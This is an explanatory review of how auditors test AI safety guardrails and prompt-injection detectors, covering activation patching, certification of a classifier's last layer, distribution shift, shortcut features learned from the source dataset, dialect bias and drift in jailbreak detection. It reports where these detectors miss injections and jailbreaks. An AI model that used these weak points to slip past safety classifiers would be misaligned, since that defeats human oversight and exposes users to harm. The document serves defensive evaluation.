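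Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, studied how the small general-purpose model Gemma 2 2B makes a similar decision, whether C or C++ code is vulnerable. They replaced a layer's activations with their average over the dataset and tested the model on samples it had classified correctly. With layer 11 replaced, it recognised only 6% of the vulnerable samples. But replacing any of the other three layers they tested also cut the figure to below 28%, so the result does not clearly single out layer 11. They also inserted the average activation for safe code into vulnerable samples, which flipped just over 45% of the verdicts at layer 14 and fewer than 20% in the first ten layers. This experiment is closer to steering the model than to patching in the strict sense, because the inserted activation is an average rather than one taken from a particular run.

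Researchers have studied the internals of chat models much more than those of guardrail classifiers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), for example, looks for the layers and neurons that cause a model to write harmful text. Such findings may not apply to a guardrail, even one built from the same chat model, because further training can change which parts matter and because the tasks differ. Zhao and colleagues, cited by Feng and colleagues, found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, which researchers can steer independently. A component that makes a chat model refuse may therefore have no role in a guardrail's judgement of harm.

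### Proof by the worst corner

Patching tests one pair of texts at a time, while a proof could cover infinitely many activation vectors. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) argue that testing with attacks can only rule out the attacks somebody tried, and they set out to prove that a classifier flags everything in a defined harmful region.

They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, through each. For every text they recorded the vector that enters the linear head. They drew a box around these vectors by taking the lowest value $l_i$ and the highest value $u_i$ in each coordinate. The lowest logit anywhere in the box is

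$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b$$

The formula can minimize each term $w_i x_i$ separately because the coordinates of a box vary independently. It uses the lowest value of $x_i$ when $w_i$ is positive and the highest when $w_i$ is negative. The sigmoid rises with the logit, so the corner with the lowest logit also has the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box.

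Take $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$, with a first coordinate between 0.5 and 1.5 and a second between 0.2 and 1.0. The worst corner is (0.5, 1.0):

$$z_{\min}=2(0.5)-1(1.0)-0.5=-0.5,\qquad \sigma(-0.5)\approx 0.38$$

At a threshold of 0.5, certification fails. At 0.3 it would succeed.

Kezins and colleagues tried one large box for each classifier, then several smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors. They used two thresholds, one that balanced false positives and false negatives and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts in a test set. Certification failed in every configuration.

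### What the failed proofs show

A proof can fail even if no harmful text can get through. Suppose the box in the example came from three harmful texts with the vectors (0.5, 0.2), (1.0, 0.6) and (1.5, 1.0). Their scores are 0.57, 0.71 and 0.82, so the classifier catches all three at a threshold of 0.5. The corner that fails has the first text's low first coordinate and the third text's high second coordinate, and perhaps no text has both. The three vectors lie on a line, and a box turned to follow that line would pass. For this reason, Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes, without changing the logits.

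Rotation helps much less in thousands of dimensions. The final vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. If each could move the logit by up to 0.1 either way, the worst corner, where every entry lowers the logit as much as it can, would lower it by about 410. If the contributions were independent and spread evenly over that range, they would rarely add up to more than 11 in either direction. Models like Llama also normalise the length of the final vector, up to a fixed scaling of each entry, so probably no text can produce a vector with extreme values in every entry.

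Kezins and colleagues can't turn a failing corner back into a prompt, so they scored the 10,000 texts directly to show that the failures reflect real mistakes. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below every threshold they used. Each classifier therefore missed at least one text, which is the most useful finding for an auditor. But these misses also make the result for the single large boxes inevitable, since a box that contains a missed text must contain a failing point. Ordinary testing on the same texts would have shown the same thing. The result for the smaller boxes is less predictable, because the clustering method can exclude outlying texts.

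Some boxes were also poor definitions of harm. GPT-2's large box contained 83% of harmful test texts, but its precision was only 56%, so it also contained many harmless texts. Even a perfect classifier would fail certification on such a box, because it would score those harmless texts below the threshold. Llama's large box contained only 23% of the harmful test texts. If that box had passed, the certificate would not have covered the other 77%.

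The second version of the method asks how much of a region the classifier gets right. It describes the harmful vectors with one or more Gaussian distributions (multidimensional bell curves). The logit of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_z=w\cdot\mu+b$ and variance $\sigma_z^2=w^\top\Sigma w$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors. The share above a threshold $\tau$ is then

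$$P=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean logit of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, coverage is 91% at a threshold of 0.5 and 66% at 0.8. These are the results for the real classifiers, beside the share of 100 harmful test texts that each one caught:

| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Gaussian coverage | Test texts caught | Coverage at the low threshold |
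|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 80% (same threshold) |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 100% |

Kezins and colleagues interpret BERT's 55% as a large safety gap. The difference between 55% and 86% is too wide to be sampling error in 100 texts drawn from the same source. It is more likely that the single bell curve they fitted describes BERT's vectors badly. An auditor could check this by counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Despite BERT's 100% at the low threshold of 0.13, it misses at least one of the texts used to fit the curve, which scored 0.070.

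Even a successful proof would cover only the last layer. It would guarantee that the classifier flags any prompt whose vector falls in the certified region, but an attacker succeeds by finding wording that makes the earlier layers place the vector elsewhere. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Safety From Within* that current guardrails use only the final layer's representation, although information about safety is spread across many layers. If the network loses some of that information before the final layer, analyzing the final vector cannot recover it.

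Proofs that cover the whole network are still infeasible for large transformers. According to Kezins and colleagues, exact solvers take too long, and faster methods accumulate so much error across attention layers that they can guarantee little. There is also no agreed definition of which texts are close in meaning to a given one. Testing a finite list of prompts avoids both problems. If an auditor writes down ten alternatives for each of three words in a prompt, scoring all 1,000 combinations shows how the classifier handles each one, and any failure is a prompt that people can read.

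## Does the classifier recognise harm, or only familiar wording?

An auditor can draw conclusions about other prompts from a list of tested ones only if the classifier judges both for the same reasons. A classifier that has learned what makes a request harmful should keep working when the wording changes. But if it has learned only how the harmful requests in its training data were worded, it can do as well on test data from the same source and then fail on what users write.

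### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift means that the texts a classifier meets in use differ from those in its training or test data. With $x$ for a text and $y$ for its correct label, their joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In an input shift, $p(x)$ changes but each text keeps its correct label. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or banking software. A prompt injection detector can screen every text a tool returns. When a banking tool returned "Password updated.", the open detector PIGuard gave it an injection score of 1.00. The message is harmless under any policy, but it doesn't look like a typical prompt or document.

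In a shift of class frequencies, $p(y)$ changes but harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before. Developers often train on data that is about half harmful, while harmful requests are rare in traffic. If the harmful share goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the corrected logit is

$$z'=z+\ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the share of harmful texts falls from one half to one in 1,000, correcting for the change lowers every logit by 6.9, so a score of 0.99 becomes 0.09. The ranking of texts and the AUC stay the same, but an uncorrected score of 0.99 no longer means that the text is almost certainly harmful.

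The meaning of the label can also change, which alters $p(y\mid x)$. Llama Guard should label a plainly worded question about making a bomb "unsafe", but Prompt Guard 2 should label it "benign" because it is meant to detect only attempts to override instructions. An auditor who tests Prompt Guard 2 against Llama Guard's labels will count differences in definition as errors.

A new dataset usually brings all three shifts at once, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it. The effects of small edits to a text are easier to interpret.

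### Changing one word

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several open language models, each time using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on further prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions.

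When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, most of the false alarms disappeared, so the probe had reacted mainly to the phrasing. With Llama 3.1 8B and AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, accuracy was 99.5% on the original prompts, 20.6% on the harmless versions and 96.0% on the rephrased harmless versions.

Besides flagging harmless prompts that resembled their training data, the probes missed harmful prompts that looked different from it. Probes trained on two other sets of harmful prompts caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not in their training data.

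The design of the training data makes it easy for a classifier to rely on wording. If all the harmful prompts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, any difference in style predicts the label. Wang and colleagues found that even a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs was usually over 95% accurate on the original datasets, so the task doesn't require an understanding of harm. The results on the edited prompts are better evidence of how the probes themselves behaved.

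The most useful measure for such edits is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both versions right. If it flags 95 of 100 harmful prompts and 80 of their 100 harmless versions, it gets both right in at most 20 pairs, even though its accuracy on the harmful prompts alone is 95%.

### Functional tests and trigger words

Functional test suites extend this idea from single words to kinds of language. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, groups short texts by the ability they test. For example, a hate speech classifier should flag a direct threat but not a text that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the results show an auditor which abilities the classifier lacks.

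XSTest does something similar for chatbots, with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained flagged 40% to 80% of the safe ones. Islam and Surdeanu tested their explainable guardrail LEG on XSTest after training it on three datasets separately. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports these false positive rates:

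| Training data | LEG base | LEG large |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 40.0% | 22.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| ToxicChat | 6.8% | 11.2% |

The architecture is the same in every row, so the differences come from the training data. A classifier must also catch unsafe prompts, so a low false positive rate is not enough. The base model trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 72.7 on XSTest, which implies it caught only about 62% of the unsafe prompts. The large model trained on WildGuardMix had the lowest false positive rate and an F1 of 92.9, which implies it caught about 88%.

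The usual test of this kind for prompt injection detectors is NotInject. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes it as a set of harmless prompts containing words that often occur in injections, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that it has 339 prompts. One such word is "ignore", which can introduce an attack or a request to ignore the spelling mistakes in a draft. One test in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) combines NotInject with real injections to expose detectors that flag too much when the permitted false positive rate is low.

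A classifier can pass a test for one kind of false alarm and still raise many of another kind. PIGuard, which comes from the same line of work as NotInject, was designed to avoid false alarms on trigger words. But Liu found that at its default threshold it flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. If a system had dropped every flagged output, 59.8% of the tasks would have failed even without an attack.

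### Dialects and languages

A change of dialect can raise a classifier's score even when the meaning stays the same. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the older evidence from social media. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Davidson and colleagues found bias in the same direction with each of five Twitter datasets.

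The labels were part of the problem. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues told them the likely dialect. If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, an auditor will count the false alarms it causes as correct.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used only African American annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English to label tweets in that dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of these tweets, compared with 25% of tweets in General American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in the two varieties. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American versions. One likely cause is that the dialect is rare in training data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up as little as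 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets.

None of these systems is a guardrail, and a limited search found no error rates by dialect for Llama Guard, Prompt Guard or their competitors. There is a little more evidence about languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) cites two studies in which guardrails did consistently worse on non-English text. But many evaluations can't detect such a gap. Islam and Surdeanu acknowledge that their datasets contain too few non-English prompts to judge LEG's performance on them.

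An auditor can measure the gap in false positive rates between dialects with translated pairs, instead of waiting for enough traffic from each group. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 harmless texts, each written in two dialects. The classifier flags both versions of 20 texts, only the first version of 40 and only the second version of 10. The false positive rates are 6% for the first dialect and 3% for the second. If dialect made no difference, the 50 texts with conflicting decisions should split about evenly, so a split of 40 to 10 is strong evidence of a gap. Fluent speakers still have to check that the translations kept the meaning and tone.

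### Leaving out a whole dataset

Paired edits test one change at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures more generally how much a classifier depends on familiar sources, by withholding entire datasets. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include ordinary instructions and emails from the energy company Enron.

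Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models, taken at the end of the user's message, and evaluated them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, for each part in turn. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all datasets except $D_i$ and tests on $D_i$:

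$$\mathrm{LODO}_i=\mathrm{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal D\setminus D_i},\,D_i\big)$$

Two of the 18 datasets use the same password game, so Fomin merged them and ran 17 rounds. These are the AUCs when the scores from all rounds are combined:

| Language model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
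| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are Fomin's figures. For the smallest model, the rounded AUCs would give 16.9.) A drop in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the probe ranks a harmless text above a malicious one in 8.8% of random pairs instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B at a threshold of 0.5:

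| Dataset left out | Contents | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 99.6% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Enron | Company emails | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 79.4% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, tables and code | 63.1% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |

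AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, yet the probe missed about 9% of one and 57% of the other. It also flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails. With Enron left out of the training data, many of the remaining emails came from attack datasets, so the probe may have learned to associate the email format with attacks. Results for one language model also don't predict those for another. The probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

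Part of the gap may come from combining the scores. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation produces 17 different probes, and a score of 0.3 can mean different things for each. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. A combined AUC counts these differences in scale as ranking mistakes. But they can't explain the whole gap, because the AUC within BIPIA alone was 0.655, not far above chance. *Confidently Wrong* describes another evaluation, Gate AI, that tests this problem directly by fixing one threshold at a low false positive rate and checking whether it still works on each dataset left out.

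Leaving out one dataset may be too easy a test, since a similar one can remain in the training data. Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when either AdvBench or HarmBench was left out, but fell to 44.6% when both were.

### Recognising the dataset

A classifier can score well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a text comes from. To test whether the activations contain this information, Fomin trained a second classifier to predict each text's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time with sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% of the time with raw activations from the last layer. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

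In this collection, a text's source strongly predicts its label. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones. The dataset sizes and malicious shares that Fomin lists are enough to calculate how well a classifier would do if it knew only which dataset each text came from. It would be right about 90% of the time if it always guessed the dataset's more common label. If it used the dataset's malicious share as its score, its AUC would be about 0.97, which is higher than any of the four probes achieved on unseen datasets.

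This calculation shows that an AUC of 0.97 would prove little on such a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the probes worked this way. Fomin also found a gap on five datasets that contain both labels, where accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

Fomin then tested whether information about the source overlaps with information about harm. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, compared with an average of 0.02 points for 16 random directions. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The two kinds of information therefore seem to share some directions, so an engineer can't simply delete the information about the source and keep all the information about harm.

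### Shortcut features

To find out which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared a probe's weights before and after each dataset was left out. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ in the probe trained without dataset $i$, its retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 2 count as 2. A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.1, even if leaving out any other dataset changes nothing. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less.

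By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma 3 27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama it is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. It also rises from 25% for the top 20 features to 43% for the top 200.

Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless texts as on malicious ones, so they are probably signs of a dataset's format. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious texts, so an auditor who compared only how often each feature was active would have mistaken them for signs of an attack. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

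Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, the main source of password extraction attacks. A feature that correctly detected such attacks would also lose its weight without Mosscap, because the probe would have almost no other examples of them. Someone would have to read the texts that activate a feature to know whether it responds to the attack or to the format of the Mosscap game.

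Removing the identified shortcuts only lowered the average AUC on unseen datasets with both labels from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

### Reweighted explanations

Fomin also uses retention to change how a probe's decisions are explained. The usual contribution of a feature is its activation $a_j$ times its weight. The new version also multiplies by retention, giving $a_jw_jr_j$. Here is an example with invented numbers:

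| Feature | Activation | Weight | Retention | Usual contribution | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the password game | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Request to ignore instructions | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The reweighted list puts the request to ignore instructions first, which most readers would find more sensible, but the probe's score depended more on the format. By the definition in the first section, the reweighted explanation is therefore more plausible and less faithful. It shows instead which of the active features would probably still count as evidence if the training data changed. An auditor should see both lists, because if a feature drops sharply in the reweighted list, the decision may rest on a shortcut.

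Reweighting changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of the 1,000 texts tested. Features that entered the top 20 had an average retention of 0.990, compared with 0.265 for those that left. Multiplying by retention would produce this difference in any case, so the result doesn't show that the new explanations are better. Fomin leaves a test with human readers to future work.

Fomin's own example shows why even the usual list needs careful reading. The prompt is a role-play in plain English about restricted chemistry, and its score is 0.896. Its ten largest contributions include features labelled "Toxic roleplay" and "Chemical/explosive", but also "Non-English/encoding" and "Garbled characters". The ten contributions add up to almost 60, while a score of 0.896 corresponds to a logit of only 2.2. If the score comes from the same probe, as the paper's formula implies, the other features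 and the constant must add up to about −57, so the list leaves out nearly everything that counted against flagging the prompt.

### Seven attempts to close the gap

Machine learning researchers have several standard methods for making a classifier rely less on the source of its data. Fomin tried six on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Gemma 3 27B:

| Method | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
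| Training the representation so that a second network can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving texts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless texts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Removing the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

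None of the methods came close to closing the gap. The first was unstable, gaining 13 points on BIPIA but losing 9 on Mosscap. Fomin did not search all possible settings, so better versions may exist. But reweighting can only change the emphasis among the available texts. If a kind of attack occurs in just one dataset, no weighting of the other 16 can train the probe to detect it.

### Other tests on unfamiliar data

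These probes are simpler than most guardrails, but fully trained classifiers show the same pattern. LEG's developers trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on all three. The F1 scores of the large version are:

| Training data | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

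F1 depends on the share of unsafe prompts, so scores can be compared fairly only within a column. Training on a different dataset lowers F1 by 6 to 20 points. Some of that loss may come from different definitions of "unsafe" rather than unfamiliar wording.

Even these tests include some prompts that closely match training prompts. Islam and Surdeanu measured the overlap between two prompts as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "the". They found that 10.2% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts had an overlap of at least 0.9 with a WildGuardMix training prompt. The score of 81.6 may therefore be slightly too high.

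LEG's performance fell much less on new topics than on a new dataset. Islam and Surdeanu removed four risk topics from WildGuardMix's training data and tested the base model on those topics. F1 fell from 87.3 to 62.2 on copyright violations and by only one point on fraud, stayed the same on disinformation, and rose slightly on violence. LEG had evidently learned something that carries over from one kind of harm to another, at least when the prompts come from the same source.

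A classifier can fail more severely when several features of the text change at once. In a 2026 competition, participants had to judge whether a language model's written reasoning was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that the transformer classifier XLM-RoBERTa had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test data. Flipping a coin would score up to about 0.5. The training texts averaged 40 to 56 steps of reasoning and were in one language, while the test texts averaged five steps and were in more than 15 languages. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.793 in validation and 0.500 on the test, so choosing between the two by validation score would have selected the one that did worse on the test.

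### Overlap or harder prompts?

Young found that the accuracy of Alibaba's guardrail Qwen3Guard 8B fell from 91% on prompts from public datasets to 34% on 145 new prompts that Young wrote. The public prompts, or close copies, may have been in its training data, or the new prompts may have been harder. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks expected to succeed, and says the results can't prove that the training data overlapped with the public prompts.

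Differences in text difficulty can't explain the gap in Fomin's experiment, because cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out evaluation score the same texts. Exact copies across datasets don't explain it either. Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had such copies, but all of them were harmless, and they would make unseen datasets look easier. Near-copies within a dataset could still inflate the cross-validation score.

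Liu's study comes closest to testing whether a detector benefits from having seen the attacks themselves. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, so that the outputs were certain to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks inserted. For four of the 15 detectors, the table shows the share of injections each caught at a false positive rate of 1%. τ-bench simulates customer service, and Liu placed attacks from InjecAgent in its product names.

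| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated (Kendall's τ = 0.01). A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a detector that misses nearly every AgentDojo injection at that false positive rate.

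PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, which probably explains its lead on that benchmark. The data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts. Inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those it had not. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on texts laid out like an agent's inputs. Liu concludes that the form of the training texts matters more than whether the classifier has seen the attack strings.

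This is good evidence against the simplest version of the overlap explanation, in which a detector succeeds by memorising the attack. The two percentages are less precise than they look, because only nine of the attacks were absent from PIGuard's training data. Liu could audit the training data of just two detectors, and the search could detect only exact copies, so it would have missed rewritten versions of the test attacks.

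A control classifier that can't have been trained on the public prompts would help separate the effect of overlap from that of harder prompts. Liu prompted Llama 3.1 8B to judge tool outputs as such a control, because its training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release. It caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections and Qwen2.5 7B caught 57.4%, so there is no sign that training on them raised Qwen's score. The same method would work for a drop like the one in Young's study. If a guardrail fell from 91% to 34% while a control classifier fell from 80% to 40% on the same two sets of prompts, about 40 of the guardrail's 57 lost points would be due to harder prompts. The other 17 could come from overlap or from training on similar wording.

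## How can an auditor tell that a deployed classifier is getting worse?

A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same text the same score. Its error rates can still rise when users send different texts, attackers find new wording, or the company changes its rules. Companies also update classifiers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's in the summer of 2026. An auditor can detect an update by scoring the same set of texts every week, since the scores change only if the classifier does. To find out whether the classifier still works on what users send, the auditor needs evidence from current traffic.

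### Nine months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector got worse over time, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and left it unchanged for the other nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

About three quarters of the jailbreaks have simulated dates. The researchers took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them. They drew ten prompts for each day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes at the time. The results are good evidence that a detector trained on early jailbreaks does worse on later ones, but the speed of the decline depends partly on this model of how users choose templates.

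A limited search of papers up to late 2026 found no newer measurements of a guardrail's performance over time. The closest parallels are studies of other detectors. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of malware-generated web addresses on data from 2017 to 2025, and misses rose sharply as the gap between training and testing widened. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), which followed detectors of AI agents' code over 15 months, performance seemed to depend more on what was in each month's test data than on the time since training. An auditor therefore can't assume that a guardrail loses a fixed amount of accuracy each month.

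### Retraining on the detector's own labels

People can't label every prompt every week, so Piet and colleagues had the detector label the new prompts each week, then trained a new detector on all the prompts so far. Only the first month's labels came from people. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the nine months, and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining with a correct label for every prompt did no better.

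Retraining a detector on its own labels works if the wording of jailbreaks changes slowly. Suppose the detector flags any prompt with a logit above 0, and known jailbreaks average 3. If new wording lowers the average to 2.5, the detector still labels most of the new jailbreaks correctly, and training on them can bring the average back to 3. But if prompts that use a new technique get a logit of −1, the detector labels them harmless, and retraining on those labels makes the next detector more confident in the same mistake.

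The method also failed when the researchers gave it less to work with:

| Change to the method | False positive rate | Caught with self-labels | Caught without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| One week of human labels instead of a month | 1% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| One week of human labels, retraining every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Retraining only on the half of prompts with the least certain labels | 1% | 97.8% | 98.0% |

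Piet and colleagues ran the last three experiments only once, so differences of half a point could be chance, but the loss of nearly all the benefit is less likely to be. The last row is surprising because uncertain prompts seem the most useful to train on, though the detector is also most likely to mislabel them. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) similarly found that, at the same labelling rate, classifiers of network devices did better when retrained on randomly chosen traffic than on traffic picked by a drift detector.

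Automatic retraining can also fit the classifier to a fault in its data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that corrupted data can look like real drift even though the rule the classifier should learn has not changed. If a software bug cuts every prompt off after 100 characters, the right response is to fix the bug rather than retrain on the shortened prompts. An auditor should also ask where a company's accuracy figures come from, because grading a detector against its own labels hides everything it misses.

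### Testing what a prompt does

To catch new jailbreak techniques, Piet and colleagues added a monitor that tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The monitor then combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model. The monitor reports a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

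At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector caught 99.8% of all attempts, so the monitor can't replace it. But on two families of automatically generated attacks not in the dataset, the monitor caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. An auditor could use such a monitor to find examples for people to check, but it can't find an attack if the first harm filter doesn't flag the answer.

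### Signals that need no labels

Labeling texts is slow and expensive, so companies also watch for changes in the texts and the classifier's scores. For example, they can train a second classifier to tell last month's texts from this month's. If its AUC is near 0.5 on texts held back from training, it cannot tell the two months apart. With 1,000 held-back texts from each month, chance can produce an AUC of 0.525.

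An auditor can train a second classifier to tell this month's texts from last month's, but its AUC depends on how much of the traffic has changed, whether or not the change causes errors. If 30% of this month's texts are in a language that nobody used last month, the AUC can reach 0.65 even if the guardrail handles that language perfectly. If 1% are a new kind of attack that the guardrail always misses, the best possible AUC is only 0.505. The auditor can still use the second classifier to choose what to read, because the texts it most confidently assigns to this month show what is new.

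Another signal is a text's distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance compares the classifier's vector for the text, $h$, with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the training vectors:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Suppose the training vectors have a mean of zero and two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The vector (2, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is ordinary, while (0, 2) has a distance of 4, which is very unusual. A rising average distance shows that users are sending unfamiliar texts, such as output from a new software tool. The classifier may still handle these texts well, so the rise can be a false alarm. A missed failure is more dangerous. If the network gives a disguised harmful request nearly the same vector as a harmless training text, the classifier misses the request and the distance is small.

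A fall in the classifier's confidence can also indicate trouble. For a score $p$, the confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The energy score uses the logits before softmax:

$$E=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

An auditor can track a classifier's confidence and its energy, which is the negative log of the sum of its exponentiated logits. Higher energy often means a less familiar text. Logits of 2 and 0.5 for "safe" and "unsafe" give the same confidence as logits of 12 and 10.5, about 0.82, but the energies are −2.2 and −12.2. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing any probability, so ordinary training does little to constrain its overall level. For a classifier with a single logit, energy gives no information beyond the score. Neither signal helps detect confident mistakes. If a new attack gets an "unsafe" score of 0.001, average confidence may even rise.

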